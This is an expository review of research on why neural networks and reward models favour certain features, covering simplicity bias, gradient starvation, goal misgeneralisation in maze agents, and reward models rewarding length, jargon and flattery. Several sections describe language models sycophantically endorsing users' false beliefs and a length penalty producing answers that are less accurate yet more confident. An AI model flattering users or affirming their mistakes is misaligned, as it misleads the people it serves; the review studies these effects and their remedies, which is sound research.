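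"Simple" can be defined in several ways, though. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists definitions including the number of straight cuts, the number of parameters, and the length of the shortest program that computes the function, and suggests that in practice they probably agree most of the time. The feature in Paren's experiments is whether a hidden half of a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Lengthening the string makes the feature less available, and adding random errors to the labels makes it less predictive. Transformers, the networks behind language models, handled noisy labels better than plain multilayer networks did, but struggled to learn the long strings even with a lot of data, while the plain networks kept improving as the data grew. The two kinds of network also differed in size and training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect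 of architecture, but it does show that a ranking of features measured on one network needn't hold for another. The choice of optimiser, the rule for turning errors into weight changes, may matter too. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes a simplified setting in which ordinary gradient descent learns the strongest patterns in the data one at a time, while a newer alternative doesn't follow this gradual order.

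More data can also change which feature wins. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The total cost of relying on a feature is

total bits = bits to describe the rule + N × extra bits per example

where N is the number of examples and the extra bits reflect how badly the rule predicts them. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.2 bits per example, while the intended rule takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.05. The shortcut is cheaper up to 6,000 examples, and the intended rule is cheaper after that. In tests with coloured digits, networks switched features in the order that this calculation predicted. But the switch depends on the shortcut making more mistakes than the intended rule, so it would never come for a proxy that fits the training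 data perfectly, as in CoinRun. Marty and colleagues add that more data can even do harm, by making it worthwhile to learn a complicated cue that is specific to the training environments.

### Gradient starvation

Neural networks tend to favor simpler features, which is called simplicity bias, and gradient starvation explains why they often fail to learn the competing ones. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) developed a more general theory in *Gradient Starvation*.

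A classifier is usually trained to minimise the penalty −log σ(m), where m is the margin by which it favours the correct label. Each example changes the network's weights in proportion to 1 − σ(m). At first m is about 0, so this factor is about 0.5. Once an easy feature has raised m to 4, the factor is about 0.018, nearly 28 times smaller. The example may contain a second, more informative feature, but the network already classifies the example correctly, so training hardly changes the weights that could detect that feature.

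Pezeshki and colleagues say that one feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove that, in a simplified network with two features that overlap in the training examples, the stronger feature starves the weaker. They also show this in a small experiment with two curved, interlocking groups of points. When the groups overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network learned a curved boundary that used both axes. After a small shift opened a narrow gap between the groups, it learned an almost straight boundary through the gap and ignored the vertical axis. Longer training and the usual remedies for overfitting didn't change this, but a penalty on large outputs did. This supports the proposed mechanism, because the penalty stops the easy feature from driving up the margin.

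If early learning limits later learning, the order of training should matter. Some direct evidence for this comes from classifiers. Lampinen and colleagues report in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) that features learned earlier take up more of a network's internal activity, even after it has learned all of them. According to *Representation biases* (2025), training a network on the hard feature first narrows the gap between hard and easy features but doesn't close it. So a feature's availability depends partly on the network's design and partly on what the network has already learned.

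### Maze agents with a known history

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tries to predict an agent's preferences from its training history. The agents move through random mazes of 8 × 8 squares and see only the pixels. In each training stage, the goal is one coloured shape, such as a red cross. An agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, and loses 0.1 points for every other step. Three colours (red, blue and black) and four shapes (cross, plus, ring and diamond) make 12 possible goals.

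Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then copied each of these 12 agents eight times and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black goal. They left blue goals out of this second stage because blue's role would have mirrored red's. This gave 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. For the modelling, they trained another 190 agents with a distractor in the maze, an object that had no effect on the reward, which brought the total to 298.

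For the test, they put two objects in the maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if either, within 200 steps. They added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They tested every agent on each pair 100 times. In training, the agents had never had to choose between, say, a green plus and a blue ring, so their choices could have been erratic.

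A single scale describes each agent's choices fairly well. For each agent, Brown and Young fitted Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, which follow the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs of objects, then used them to predict which object the agent chose more often in each remaining pair. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were right 89.73% of the time. This doesn't yet show that the scores could be predicted from the agent's training history, because they were fitted to the agent's own choices.

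### Shape, persistence and blocking

Averaging the scores of all objects that share a feature gives a rough value for that feature. Among agents with a single stage of training, shape generally outweighed colour. For example, an agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things. The cross was the most influential feature and black was the least, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. Colour sometimes outweighed shape, however. The diamond was a weak shape, and an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red things to diamonds.

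Earlier work had suggested the opposite. Hermann and Lampinen found that colour took priority over shape, and the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated the yellow gem result by training over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. Most agents again preferred the gem to a red line. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem, although they differed only in their random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the levels it trains on.

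Their explanation is that the network receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and a yellow object appears in both the red and the green grid. An agent can learn to find the line in either. Agents that relied on the red grid would go for the yellow gem, since a green line doesn't stand out there, and those that relied on the green grid would tend to go for the green line. Which grid an agent uses depends on the seed. In a follow-up test, an agent's preference between red and green lines accounted for about half of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line. An apparent preference for colour over shape can therefore be a by-product of how computers store images. Whether shape or colour matters more seems to depend on the network, the objects and the way they are drawn, so "shape outweighs colour" is best read as a finding about Brown and Young's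 mazes.

The results for two-stage agents are more surprising. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross went for crosses, as expected, but it kept strong preferences for blue things and for diamonds. Across the two-stage agents generally, features that appeared only in the first goal ended up with much higher values than in otherwise matching agents that had never trained on them, even after three million steps of training on something else.

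When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it much less about the new one. Agents that trained on another red object before the red cross came to value red more and crosses far less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. An agent's score usually dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, but in some cases it didn't drop at all, because the agent was already heading for objects that shared a feature with the new goal. This may explain why agents learned less about the new feature, since an agent that already earns the reward has little left to learn from it. Brown and Young connect this to gradient starvation and to an effect in animal learning called blocking, in which an animal that has learned that a tone predicts food learns little about a light later added to the tone.

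### A model of how the preferences form

To turn these patterns into predictions, Brown and Young propose a model called latent policy gradients. It tracks ten numbers, w, for each agent instead of the network's 4.8 million parameters, and simulates how training would change those numbers if they alone determined the agent's behaviour.

The model represents an object by a list φ with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for the rest. Its value to the agent is

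v = φ · S w

where S is a table, the same for all agents, that sets how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature spills over to another. If S is the identity, meaning that all features learn equally fast and nothing spills over, v is just the sum of the weights for the object's colour and shape. Doing nothing has a value of 0, so with only the goal in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability p = σ(v).

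Training then increases the quantity

J = p + τ h(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The first term is the chance of reaching the goal. The second, weighted by τ, is an entropy bonus that is largest when the agent is undecided. Without the bonus, v would grow forever.

The chain rule gives the direction in which training moves w. It has three factors:

- The derivative of J with respect to p is 1 + τ log((1 − p)/p). Because p = σ(v), the logarithm equals −v, so this factor is 1 − τv.
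- The derivative of p with respect to v is p(1 − p).
- The derivative of v with respect to w is Sᵀφ, where Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns exchanged.

Multiplying them gives

gradient = (1 − τv) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ

Everything before Sᵀφ is a single number. Training on one goal can therefore move w only along the line Sᵀφ, and it stops when 1 − τv reaches zero, which happens when v = 1/τ. This is the target value. To find where w ends up, write the new weights as the old ones plus some multiple of Sᵀφ and choose the multiple that makes v equal to the target:

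new w = old w + [(1/τ − old v) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

Here ‖Sᵀφ‖² is the sum of the squares of the entries of Sᵀφ. The weights that give the goal its target value form a hyperplane, the equivalent of a plane in ten-dimensional space. Sᵀφ is perpendicular to this hyperplane, so the update moves w to the nearest point on it. In this model, each training stage is one such projection, starting where the last one ended. The formula assumes that each stage runs to completion. Brown and Young's simulation takes 100 small steps per stage, and when there is a distractor, it also pushes w away from the distractor's features.

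### Red cross first, or black cross first?

A small example with four features, in the order (cross, plus, red, black), reproduces most of the findings. In this example, S is the identity, the target value is 4, and all weights start at zero.

The agent first trains on a red cross, φ = (1, 0, 1, 0). Its value is 0, which is 4 below the target. The update splits this difference equally between the weights of the two active features, so w becomes (2, 0, 2, 0). The next goal is a black cross, φ = (1, 0, 0, 1). It already has a value of 2 because of its shape, so it is only 2 below the target. The weight of each of its features increases by 1, and w becomes (3, 0, 2, 1).

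Suppose the agent now chooses between a red plus (value 2) and a black plus (value 1). Ignoring episodes in which it reaches neither, it should choose red with probability σ(1), or about 0.73. It prefers red even though its most recent training was on black. An agent that trains on the black cross first and the red cross second ends with weights (3, 0, 1, 2) and chooses the black plus with the same probability. The two agents have opposite preferences, although they trained on the same goals for the same time and both fully satisfy the target for the last goal they trained on.

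The blocking shows in the weight for black. An agent trained only on the black cross would end at (2, 0, 0, 2), with a weight of 2 for black. If the agent is trained on the red cross first, the weight for black reaches only 1, because the cross already supplies half of the value needed for the goal. The weight for the cross, which both stages share, rises from 2 to 3, and the weight for red stays at 2 because nothing in the second stage lowers it.

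When two goals share no feature, the order of training doesn't change the final weights. After training on the red cross, a black plus has a value of 0, so training on it adds the full 4 and brings the weights to (2, 2, 2, 2). The reverse order gives the same weights because the two weight changes are perpendicular. Brown and Young's agents fit this pattern, since reversing the stages had strong effects when the goals shared a feature but not when they didn't.

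With the real S, the features share the correction unequally. Brown and Young take each feature's strength from the product SSᵀ, which gives 8.9 for the cross, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black. If an agent starts from zero, and allowing for spillover, about two thirds of the value it learns from a red cross goes to the shape. For a red diamond, about 56% goes to red, which matches the exception among the single-stage agents. Some value also spills over from diamonds to circles, perhaps because the two look alike at 16 × 16 pixels.

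### How well does it predict?

Each agent's ten weights follow from its training history alone. But S, τ and a common starting weight, 57 numbers in total, come from fitting the model to the observed choices of many agents. So the method can't predict preferences for a new kind of network or object without first watching some similar agents choose.

Brown and Young compared the model with several alternatives. A memoryless version uses only the last goal. An order-blind version uses both goals but not their order. Another version allows no spillover between features. They scored each by the gap between the predicted and observed chances of the three outcomes (the first object, the second, or neither), where 0 is perfect.

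| Version | Loss on held-out training histories | Loss on two-stage agents after fitting to one-stage agents only | Correct about the preferred object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 87.7% |
| Order-blind | 0.155 | 0.202 | 87.1% |
| No spillover | 0.179 | 0.207 | 84.2% |
| Memoryless | 0.207 | 0.264 | 77.3% |
| Equal chances for all outcomes | 0.368 | 0.378 | n/a |

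The memoryless version does much worse than the full model, so knowing only an agent's latest training is not enough. The middle column is perhaps the most impressive result, because the model was fitted without any agents trained in two stages and still predicted such agents far better than chance. The percentages in the last column need more caution, because Brown and Young calculated them on the same agents they had used for fitting and left out near-ties. When they discarded the episodes in which the agent reached neither object and looked only at which of the two it favoured, accuracy fell to 79.0% for the full model, 78.6% for the order-blind version and 71.7% for the memoryless version. The 79.0% is probably the fairer figure to compare with the 89.73% from watching each agent's own choices.

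The order-blind version does nearly as well, even though reversing the order can reverse a preference. On held-out histories, its disadvantage is smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Part of the reason is that order can rarely matter in this set of agents. Of the 96 two-stage agents without distractors, 48 trained on goals with no feature in common, eight trained on the same goal twice, and only 40 trained on goals that shared exactly one feature.

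Even for those 40, the two versions agree about most choices. In the worked example, training on both goals at once would give weights of about (2.67, 0, 1.33, 1.33). These still make the cross the most valuable feature and the plus worthless, and their only error is to predict a tie between red and black. The memoryless version's weights of (2, 0, 0, 2) produce a worse error, giving the black plus an 88% chance of beating the red one. Brown and Young conclude that order accounts for a small part of the overall variation, but add that their model may not fully capture how order works. Order would presumably matter more in a longer history with many overlapping goals, such as a language model's, but their experiment doesn't test that.

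### Additive values and single runs

The model assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. It can't describe an agent that wants red crosses but has no interest in other red things or other crosses. To estimate how much error this assumption adds, Brown and Young fitted values directly to each agent's choices. The best possible additive fit had a loss of 0.125, and giving every object its own independent value lowered it to 0.092. Objects in these mazes are simple combinations of colour and shape, so the assumption may add more error elsewhere. Honesty in a language model, for example, may not break down into separate features whose values add up.

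The experiments also used one learning algorithm, one network design, one kind of task and at most two stages. Brown and Young note that much longer training might weaken the influence of salient features and early goals.

Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results show why that matters. Brown and Young reply that their many similar training histories serve a similar purpose to repeated runs. This is reasonable for averages over dozens of agents, where accidents in single runs tend to cancel out, but any of the individual agents they use as illustrations might have turned out differently on a second run.

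Averages can also hide rare cases. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the random seed, and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent combined high competence with a strong preference for a white gem over a yellow line. It had the same goals and rewards in training as the other agents, so no model that predicts preferences from goals and rewards could have identified it. Finding it took hundreds of repeated runs, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider infeasible for the largest AI models.

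## Why do reward models favour long, formatted and flattering answers?

The maze agents learned from a reward that followed a fixed rule, but a reward model learns from people's choices without being given their reasons. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures showing that annotators chose the longer answer 56–63% of the time across several open datasets. The longer answers may have contained more of what people needed, or annotators may have taken length as a sign of effort, but the training penalty is the same either way.

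Formatting provides a worked example. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a public collection behind many open reward models. When only one of the two answers was structured, for instance as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. Suppose a reward model could detect nothing except structure, and gave structured answers an extra score of w. Its average penalty on these pairs would be

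−0.655 log σ(w) − 0.345 log σ(−w)

This is smallest when σ(w) = 0.655, so w = ln(0.655/0.345) ≈ 0.64. When only one answer contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time, and the same calculation gives jargon a weight of about 0.18.

A real reward model processes the whole answer, so it could give most of the credit to whatever made the structured answers better. But layout and length are much easier to detect than accuracy, and the classifier experiments showed that networks rely on easily detected features more than their predictive power justifies.

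### How optimisation magnifies a small tilt

A score advantage of 0.64 corresponds to a mild preference, winning about two choices in three. A language model trained against that score can end up with a much stronger habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the standard formula for a policy that maximises reward while paying a cost for moving away from the original policy:

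new probability ∝ original probability × e^(β × score)

Suppose a model originally writes lists in 20% of its answers, and only layout affects the score. Training multiplies the odds of a list by e^(0.64β), where β is the optimisation pressure. The share of answers with lists rises to 32% at β = 1, 63% at β = 3 and 86% at β = 5.

Developers sometimes use a simpler method called best-of-N, in which the model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. If each answer again has a 20% chance of being a list, the chance that at least one of ten is a list is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The reward model will pick a list that often if the answers score equally in other respects. A weight of 0.01 on lists would have the same effect as 0.64, because best-of-N uses only the ranking. In practice, answers also differ in other ways that affect their scores, and those differences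 would often matter more than a weight of 0.01.

For the general case, Shapira and colleagues show that the share of answers with some feature changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the original share, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(β × score) for answers with and without the feature, and Z is the average for all answers. If the original model almost never shows the feature, p(1 − p) is close to zero and there is little to amplify. The exponential also gives great influence to the highest scores. Under strong pressure, a few answers with exceptional scores can make a feature spread even if answers with that feature score lower on average.

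### Rewritten answers and human votes

Correlations in the training data can't show whether a reward model rewards length itself or the detail that usually comes with it. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore created pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) or vagueness, with 100 questions for each. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other so that both answers carried the side effects of rewriting.

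Three people then voted on each pair. Crowd workers judged four of the features, and the researchers judged vagueness because the questions required knowledge of language technology. The researchers then measured skew and miscalibration in four reward models trained on Skywork data. Skew is the share of pairs in which the model scores the exaggerated version higher. Miscalibration is the share in which its ranking differs from the human majority's.

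Across the study, models preferred the exaggerated version more than 60% of the time, and miscalibration averaged 39.4%, but both figures varied widely between features. The reward models chose the padded answer in 60.1% of the length pairs, compared with 33.7% for people. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. Miscalibration was above 50% for both jargon and vagueness. The models favoured structure by far the most, choosing the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, but people chose it about as often, and miscalibration was only around 15%.

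Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three general-purpose language models as judges, asking each which of two answers was better. These judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. They preferred the sycophantic answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs. People preferred it about half the time, and the reward models slightly less often. Replacing a reward model with a language model as judge could therefore make flattery a bigger problem.

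The correlation between each feature and the votes on the rewritten pairs shows how strongly that feature predicted choices. Averaged over the five features, it was −0.12 for people, who slightly disliked the exaggerated features, and +0.36 for a reward model, which moderately favoured them. The rewritten pairs help distinguish a preference for length from a preference for information, because their extra length is mostly padding, whereas in ordinary data a longer answer often contains more information.

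Part of the measured miscalibration comes from disagreement among people. The published agreement rates imply that, among pairs with a clear majority, the three voters were unanimous on only 16% of the length pairs, compared with 57% of the vagueness pairs. A second panel would probably have reversed many of the two-to-one votes on length. The evidence that reward models overvalue vagueness is therefore stronger than the evidence that they overvalue length, although the gap between 60.1% and 33.7% is too large to dismiss.

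### Why more comparisons may not help

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* that collecting more comparisons generally won't teach a reward model to ignore such features. They analyse direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In their simplified setting, an answer's score is a weighted sum of core features, which determine its true value, and spurious features, which do not.

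Their result is easiest to follow with one feature of each kind, say quality and length. For every comparison, subtract the rejected answer's features from the chosen answer's, and scale the features so that the average squared difference is 1. Let a be the chosen answer's average lead in quality, b its average lead in length, and ρ the average product of the two differences, which measures how far they go together. As long as the differences in score stay small, training settles on weights proportional to

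- quality: (a − ρb) / (1 − ρ²)
- length: (b − ρa) / (1 − ρ²)

A reward model can put weight on length in two ways. Moya and colleagues call the first "mean spurious bias", in which chosen answers are longer on average, so b is not zero. The second is "leakage", in which length and quality are correlated, so ρ is not zero and some of the weight that should go to quality goes to length. If a is 0.2, b is 0.1 and ρ is 0.2, quality gets a weight of 0.1875 and length gets 0.0625, a third as much. Neither formula includes the number of comparisons, so more data from the same source only gives a more precise estimate of the same unwanted weight.

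Under the theorem, length "generically" gets some weight, but the weight is zero when b = ρa, which here means b = 0.04. This happens when longer answers win only as often as their link with quality would predict. If annotators judged by quality alone, with the random errors that the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, and the model could measure quality perfectly, the best weight for length would be exactly zero, however strongly length and quality were correlated. Length gains weight when annotators also like it for its own sake, or when the model measures quality poorly and length helps it estimate quality. Both conditions are probably common, but the correlation alone doesn't guarantee either.

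Favouring length does no harm as long as length predicts quality as it did in training. To test what happens when such a relationship changes, Moya and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to choose between pairs of invented hotels. Features such as price, distance and star rating determined a hotel's true value. Irrelevant details, such as lobby size and building age, correlated with that value in training. The model chose the better hotel 92% of the time on new pairs of the same kind, 74% when the irrelevant details no longer predicted value, and 64% when they predicted the opposite.

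In a separate test with a small neural network, accuracy under reversed correlations stayed at only about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 comparisons, according to *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*, a post about the same research.

### From annotators' choices to agreeable assistants

Sycophancy shows how a bias in comparisons can reach the assistants people use. Shapira and colleagues define it as affirming a user's stated or implied view even when that view is false or unwise. To test whether reward models encourage it, they added a wrong belief to factual questions, for example by having the user suggest an incorrect answer while admitting uncertainty. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models.

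On roughly 30–40% of the questions, answers that endorsed the misconception had the higher average score. With best-of-N selection, choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on these questions and reduced it on the others. A reward model that usually favours corrections can therefore still reinforce a large minority of misconceptions.

Knowing how often annotators prefer agreement is not enough to predict what a reward model will learn, because the reward gap also depends on how strongly they prefer one answer. Suppose annotators compare an agreeing answer with a correction in ten pairings, and choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine of them and 1% of the time in the tenth. The log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer are about +0.41 in each of the nine and −4.60 in the tenth, which average about −0.09. Reward learning would then slightly favour correction, although the agreeing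 answer wins most of the pairings.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that annotators might prefer agreement because it feels kinder, or because they may share the user's mistake. They conjecture that, if the second reason matters, people who judge answers to their own prompts should produce more sycophantic models than independent annotators do.

Sycophancy also extends beyond factual errors. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises results from ELEPHANT, a benchmark for how much models protect a user's self-image. Eleven models did so 45 percentage points more often than people did. In 48% of the moral conflicts tested, the models affirmed whichever side the user took. The ELEPHANT results also show that preference datasets reward this behaviour.

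Researchers still disagree about whether the comparisons are the main cause. The title of *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) suggests they are not. The paper measures sycophancy across the stages of training and distinguishes between abandoning a correct answer under pressure, adopting the user's opinions and protecting the user's self-image, which may have different causes. Under the amplification formula, optimisation can only increase agreement that the model already shows, so the model may learn the habit from pretraining text and example answers, and the reward may then strengthen it.

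### Changing the training data

If the bias comes from the comparisons, one remedy is to change them, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with counterfactual data augmentation. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, asked GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected answer, and kept the original winner. Training on these pairs teaches a reward model not to prefer a worse answer because it contains padding or jargon. With 500 to 1,000 new pairs per feature, average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

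| Feature | Change in skew (percentage points) | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. For structure and sycophancy, the reward models were no more biased than people to begin with, so the new pairs made them favour both less than people do.

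The tie-training post identifies this as a general weakness of pairs aimed at a particular feature, since nothing stops the training once the feature's weight reaches zero. Moya and colleagues propose using ties instead. A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ in spurious features, with the winner chosen at random. If the model's scores for the two answers differ by m, the average penalty is

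−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

The penalty for a tied pair is about 0.69 when the difference in score, m, is 0 and about 1.13 when m is 2. Because the two answers are equally good, any difference in score must come from spurious features, and the only way to reduce the penalty is to give those features less weight. Training stops reducing the weight when it reaches zero. Developers don't have to name the features, as long as the answers in some tied pairs differ in them.

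In the hotel experiment, adding ties kept accuracy at 92% on familiar pairs. It raised accuracy from 74% to 83% when the irrelevant details no longer predicted value, and from 64% to 87% when they predicted the opposite. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) found that the useful ties are those the current model scores most unequally, because the model learns nothing from a tie it already scores equally. With 500 ties chosen this way, accuracy on reversed hotel pairs was 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for 500 ties picked at random.

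In these experiments the researchers knew which details were irrelevant, so they could build reliable ties. Real annotators would have to judge when two answers are equally good. If flattery makes a worse answer seem as good as a better one, training on that tie would teach the model to accept flattery in place of quality. The post acknowledges this limit and presents tie training as a remedy for goal misgeneralisation, not for reward misspecification. The effect of tie training on sycophancy and verbosity in ordinary assistants remains untested.

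Wang and colleagues keep every comparison but change how much each one counts. Their method, patterning, starts with a trained reward model and samples many slightly different settings of its weights. If the settings that do well on a training pair also tend to do well on a test, giving that pair more influence should improve the test result. The pair's susceptibility, which is the covariance between the two losses with its sign reversed, estimates how the test loss would change if the pair counted more. The researchers then calculate how much each pair should count to produce the changes they want, and train the reward model again.

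The researchers used RM-Bench, which presents correct and incorrect answers in plain and elaborate styles. In its Hard part the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, and in its Easy part the right answer does. An ordinary reward model built on Gemma 2 9B scored 87.6% on Easy and 42.4% on Hard, which is worse than guessing. After patterning, it scored 73.6% and 56.6%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the method mostly traded accuracy on Easy pairs for accuracy on Hard pairs. The researchers intended this, because a model unaffected by style should do about equally well on both.

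This gain is less surprising than it may look, because the method set the weights using losses on RM-Bench. On a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, accuracy fell by 1.4 points. The reweighting also made performance collapse on harmless prompts that a model might wrongly refuse. Wang and colleagues traced this collapse to a small class of training pairs. Weights calculated for the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced the bias in the 2-billion and 27-billion versions, which suggests that the weights reflect something about the comparisons themselves.

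### When one bias replaces another

A developer can also correct the score without changing the comparisons. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy on a given prompt. When agreement would otherwise increase, that penalty is ln(m₁/m₀)/β. If agreement simply added 0.64 to the score, the penalty would be 0.64. They haven't tested this correction, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement, including implicit agreement.

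*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that penalising length can make a model less accurate and more confident. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a public reward model and subtracted a penalty for every 100 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). As they increased the penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, also fell, from 56% to 41%, while the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. The same training without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change even with the penalty, so a developer who checked only that and length would have concluded that the penalty had worked.

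Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Features that raise the score tend to be correlated, so suppressing one shifts the optimisation pressure to others. Here, hedging probably links length to confidence. Cautious phrases make answers longer, and reward models tend to favour confident answers, so dropping those phrases both avoids the length penalty and earns reward. The experiment doesn't establish that the added confidence caused the errors. The rise in confidence was small compared with the loss of accuracy, and the pressure to be brief may have damaged the answers in other ways. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

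They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish a real cure from substitution or overcorrection, even if the score accounts for the answers' true quality. The proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test set the same and varies only the language model at the start of training. This can produce any of the three outcomes, because different starting models write different answers under pressure, and the test set contains none of those answers.

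One published correction for length bias reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on a standard set of prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models ended up favouring shorter ones, and three of the four had a larger length bias than before the correction. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on reducing such biases and found none with enough evidence to rule out that it had replaced one bias with another. They recommend optimising a language model against the corrected reward and then measuring several features of what it writes.

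By this standard, the results for counterfactual pairs and patterning are incomplete. Both studies evaluated reward models on fixed pairs of answers, so neither shows how a language model would behave after training against the corrected reward.

### Features that people want

People seem to want structured answers, so favouring structure should not be called a bias. Reward models and people chose the structured version about equally often, and miscalibration was lower than for any other feature. If readers find lists easier to use, the weight that lists get in the reward is not spurious. It would be a problem only if optimisation led models to use lists where prose works better, which the formula for β suggests could happen.

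*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they valued in AI answers with how they rated those answers. Length carried the most weight in the ratings, although the survey hadn't named it. In their own words, 32% of participants praised detail and 12% praised brevity. Yet the voters in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study usually rejected padding. Both results make sense if people want detail and length is a proxy for it. Because opinions differ, a single weight for length would suit some users and annoy others.

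A reward model can match people's choices about sycophancy and still be wrong by the designers' standards. About half of the human votes favoured the sycophantic version, so a perfectly calibrated reward model would also favour it about half the time. The slight rise in miscalibration after counterfactual training may therefore be an improvement if the designers want assistants to flatter less than people would choose.

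Analysing annotators' comparisons cannot settle what a reward model's designers should want it to reward. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, one can recover the genuine reasons behind annotators' choices without knowing the spurious features in advance. The method looks for factors that all annotators share, and it requires that none of these be spurious. If every annotator responded to flattery, it would be impossible to tell flattery from a genuine reason using the data.

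## Why does a language model find one source trustworthy or one place appealing?

A language model picks up many associations from its pretraining text, before human comparisons of its answers can teach a reward model to favour length or flattery. The text describes some cities as beautiful and some newspapers as reliable, and the model cannot visit the cities or check the newspapers' reports. If people mostly praise places that are already famous and mostly believe organisations with official-sounding names, the model can learn to use fame and official-sounding names as proxies for beauty and reliability.

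A fine-tuning experiment shows that ordinary text prediction can teach a language model to trust one source more than another. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), the training statements carried tags that stood for two sources. In the first stage, one source was reliable and the other wasn't. In the second, the model was fine-tuned on new statements from both and learned more from those with the reliable source's tag. This is sensible as long as each source stays as reliable as it was.

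Even a model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text can seem to prefer the truth. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes a collection of text that answers each question correctly half the time. If the wrong answers take ten different forms, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.05, so the correct answer scores higher in every pairwise comparison. If all the wrong answers were the same, the model would have no preference. The paper raises this as a flaw in a common way of measuring accuracy, but it also illustrates the risk that a model can favor a popular error for the same reason.

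These results show that the mechanism is possible. Researchers mostly have to infer whether it produced the preferences of the models people use, because they usually test finished models and cannot rerun the training with different text.

### Which source wins a disagreement

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models two tables about a fictional person, building or event. The tables differed in one fact, such as a date of birth, and the models had to choose between the two values. Each table came from a government agency, a newspaper, a social media user or a named individual. The researchers invented these sources too, so a model could not know how accurate a particular newspaper had been and could judge it only by the kind of name it had.

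The researchers measured how much the sources changed the probability of an answer. Suppose two tables give different answers, A and B. A model gives A a probability of 50% when neither table has a source, and 65% when A's table comes from an agency and B's from a social media user. Its preference for the agency over the user is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the probability without sources removes any preference for A that is unrelated to the sources.

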